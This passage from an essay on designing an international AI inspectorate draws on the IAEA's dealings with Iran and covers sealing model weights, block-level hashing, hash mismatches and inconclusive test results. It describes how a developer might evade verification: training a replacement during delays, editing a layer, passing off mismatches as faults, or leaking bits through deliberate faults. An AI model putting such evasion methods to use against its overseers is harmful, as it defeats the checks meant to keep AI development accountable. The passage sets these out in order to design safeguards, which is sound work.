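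Iran's case illustrates why these findings should be separate. In early 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended uranium enrichment. Iran had told the agency that threats and acts of aggression made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Yet CFJC Today also reported that Iran had let inspectors visit nearly all of its unaffected nuclear facilities. The agency could describe what it had been unable to check without deciding whether Iran's reasons were sincere.

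The IAEA's inspectors report what they find, and its board of member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the UN Security Council later adopted several resolutions requiring Iran to cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The board found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025. An AI inspectorate should separate these roles in the same way, because its analysts are better placed to measure a model than to judge a government's motives.

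It would need to work faster, though. An IAEA inquiry into uranium particles at undeclared Iranian sites began in 2018 and was still open in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*. In that time, an AI developer could release and retire many generations of models.

### Delay, mismatched weights and inconclusive results

The inspecting body should judge delay by what the developer could do with the time. Before the weights and records are sealed, a 17-day delay would give the developer enough time to train a replacement, so the agreement should set a very short deadline for sealing them and treat a missed deadline as a refusal. After sealing, a week lost to a faulty server may be only a nuisance.

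A mismatch in the hashes needs investigation before anyone calls it cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check may result from evasion, a software error or a cosmic ray that changes one bit. Treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but letting developers dismiss every mismatch as a fault would make cheating safer. The draft recommends testing the system for common false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

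More detailed hashes would help. The developer could divide a 2-terabyte file into 1,000 blocks and deposit a hash for each. A disk error would probably affect one block, while further training of the whole model would change nearly all of them. A deliberate edit to one layer might also change only a few blocks, so the developer would still have to produce an undamaged copy or explain the difference. If it could do neither, the inspecting body should report a failure to preserve the declared model and should not use the altered file to clear the developer.

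Deliberate faults can also leak information. The draft notes that the presence or absence of each one could send the inspectors a single bit. It therefore suggests that the two sides agree in advance on an acceptable fault rate and treat anything above it as suspicious.

Inspectors should also explain why a result is inconclusive. If the tests were too weak, for instance because the estimate's margin of error includes the treaty limit, the result should not count against the developer, who should keep the weights and records so that inspectors can return with a better test. If the developer withheld evidence, the report should identify what is missing and the question it would have answered. The test-ban treaty lets inspectors who disagree attach their own observations, which would also be useful here when specialists interpret the same test differently.

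If the first checkpoint in the invented case had contained random weights and every replay had matched, the inspectors would have found no evidence that this model broke the limit. But 13 days of chip use would still be unexplained, and the developer might have trained another model in that time. The inspectors' report should clear the model only as far as the sampled records allow and leave the inquiry into the developer open. If the data centre had the traffic recorders that Cankaya and colleagues propose, inspectors could ask for the data behind the hashes from those 13 days and look for a second set of weights leaving the building.
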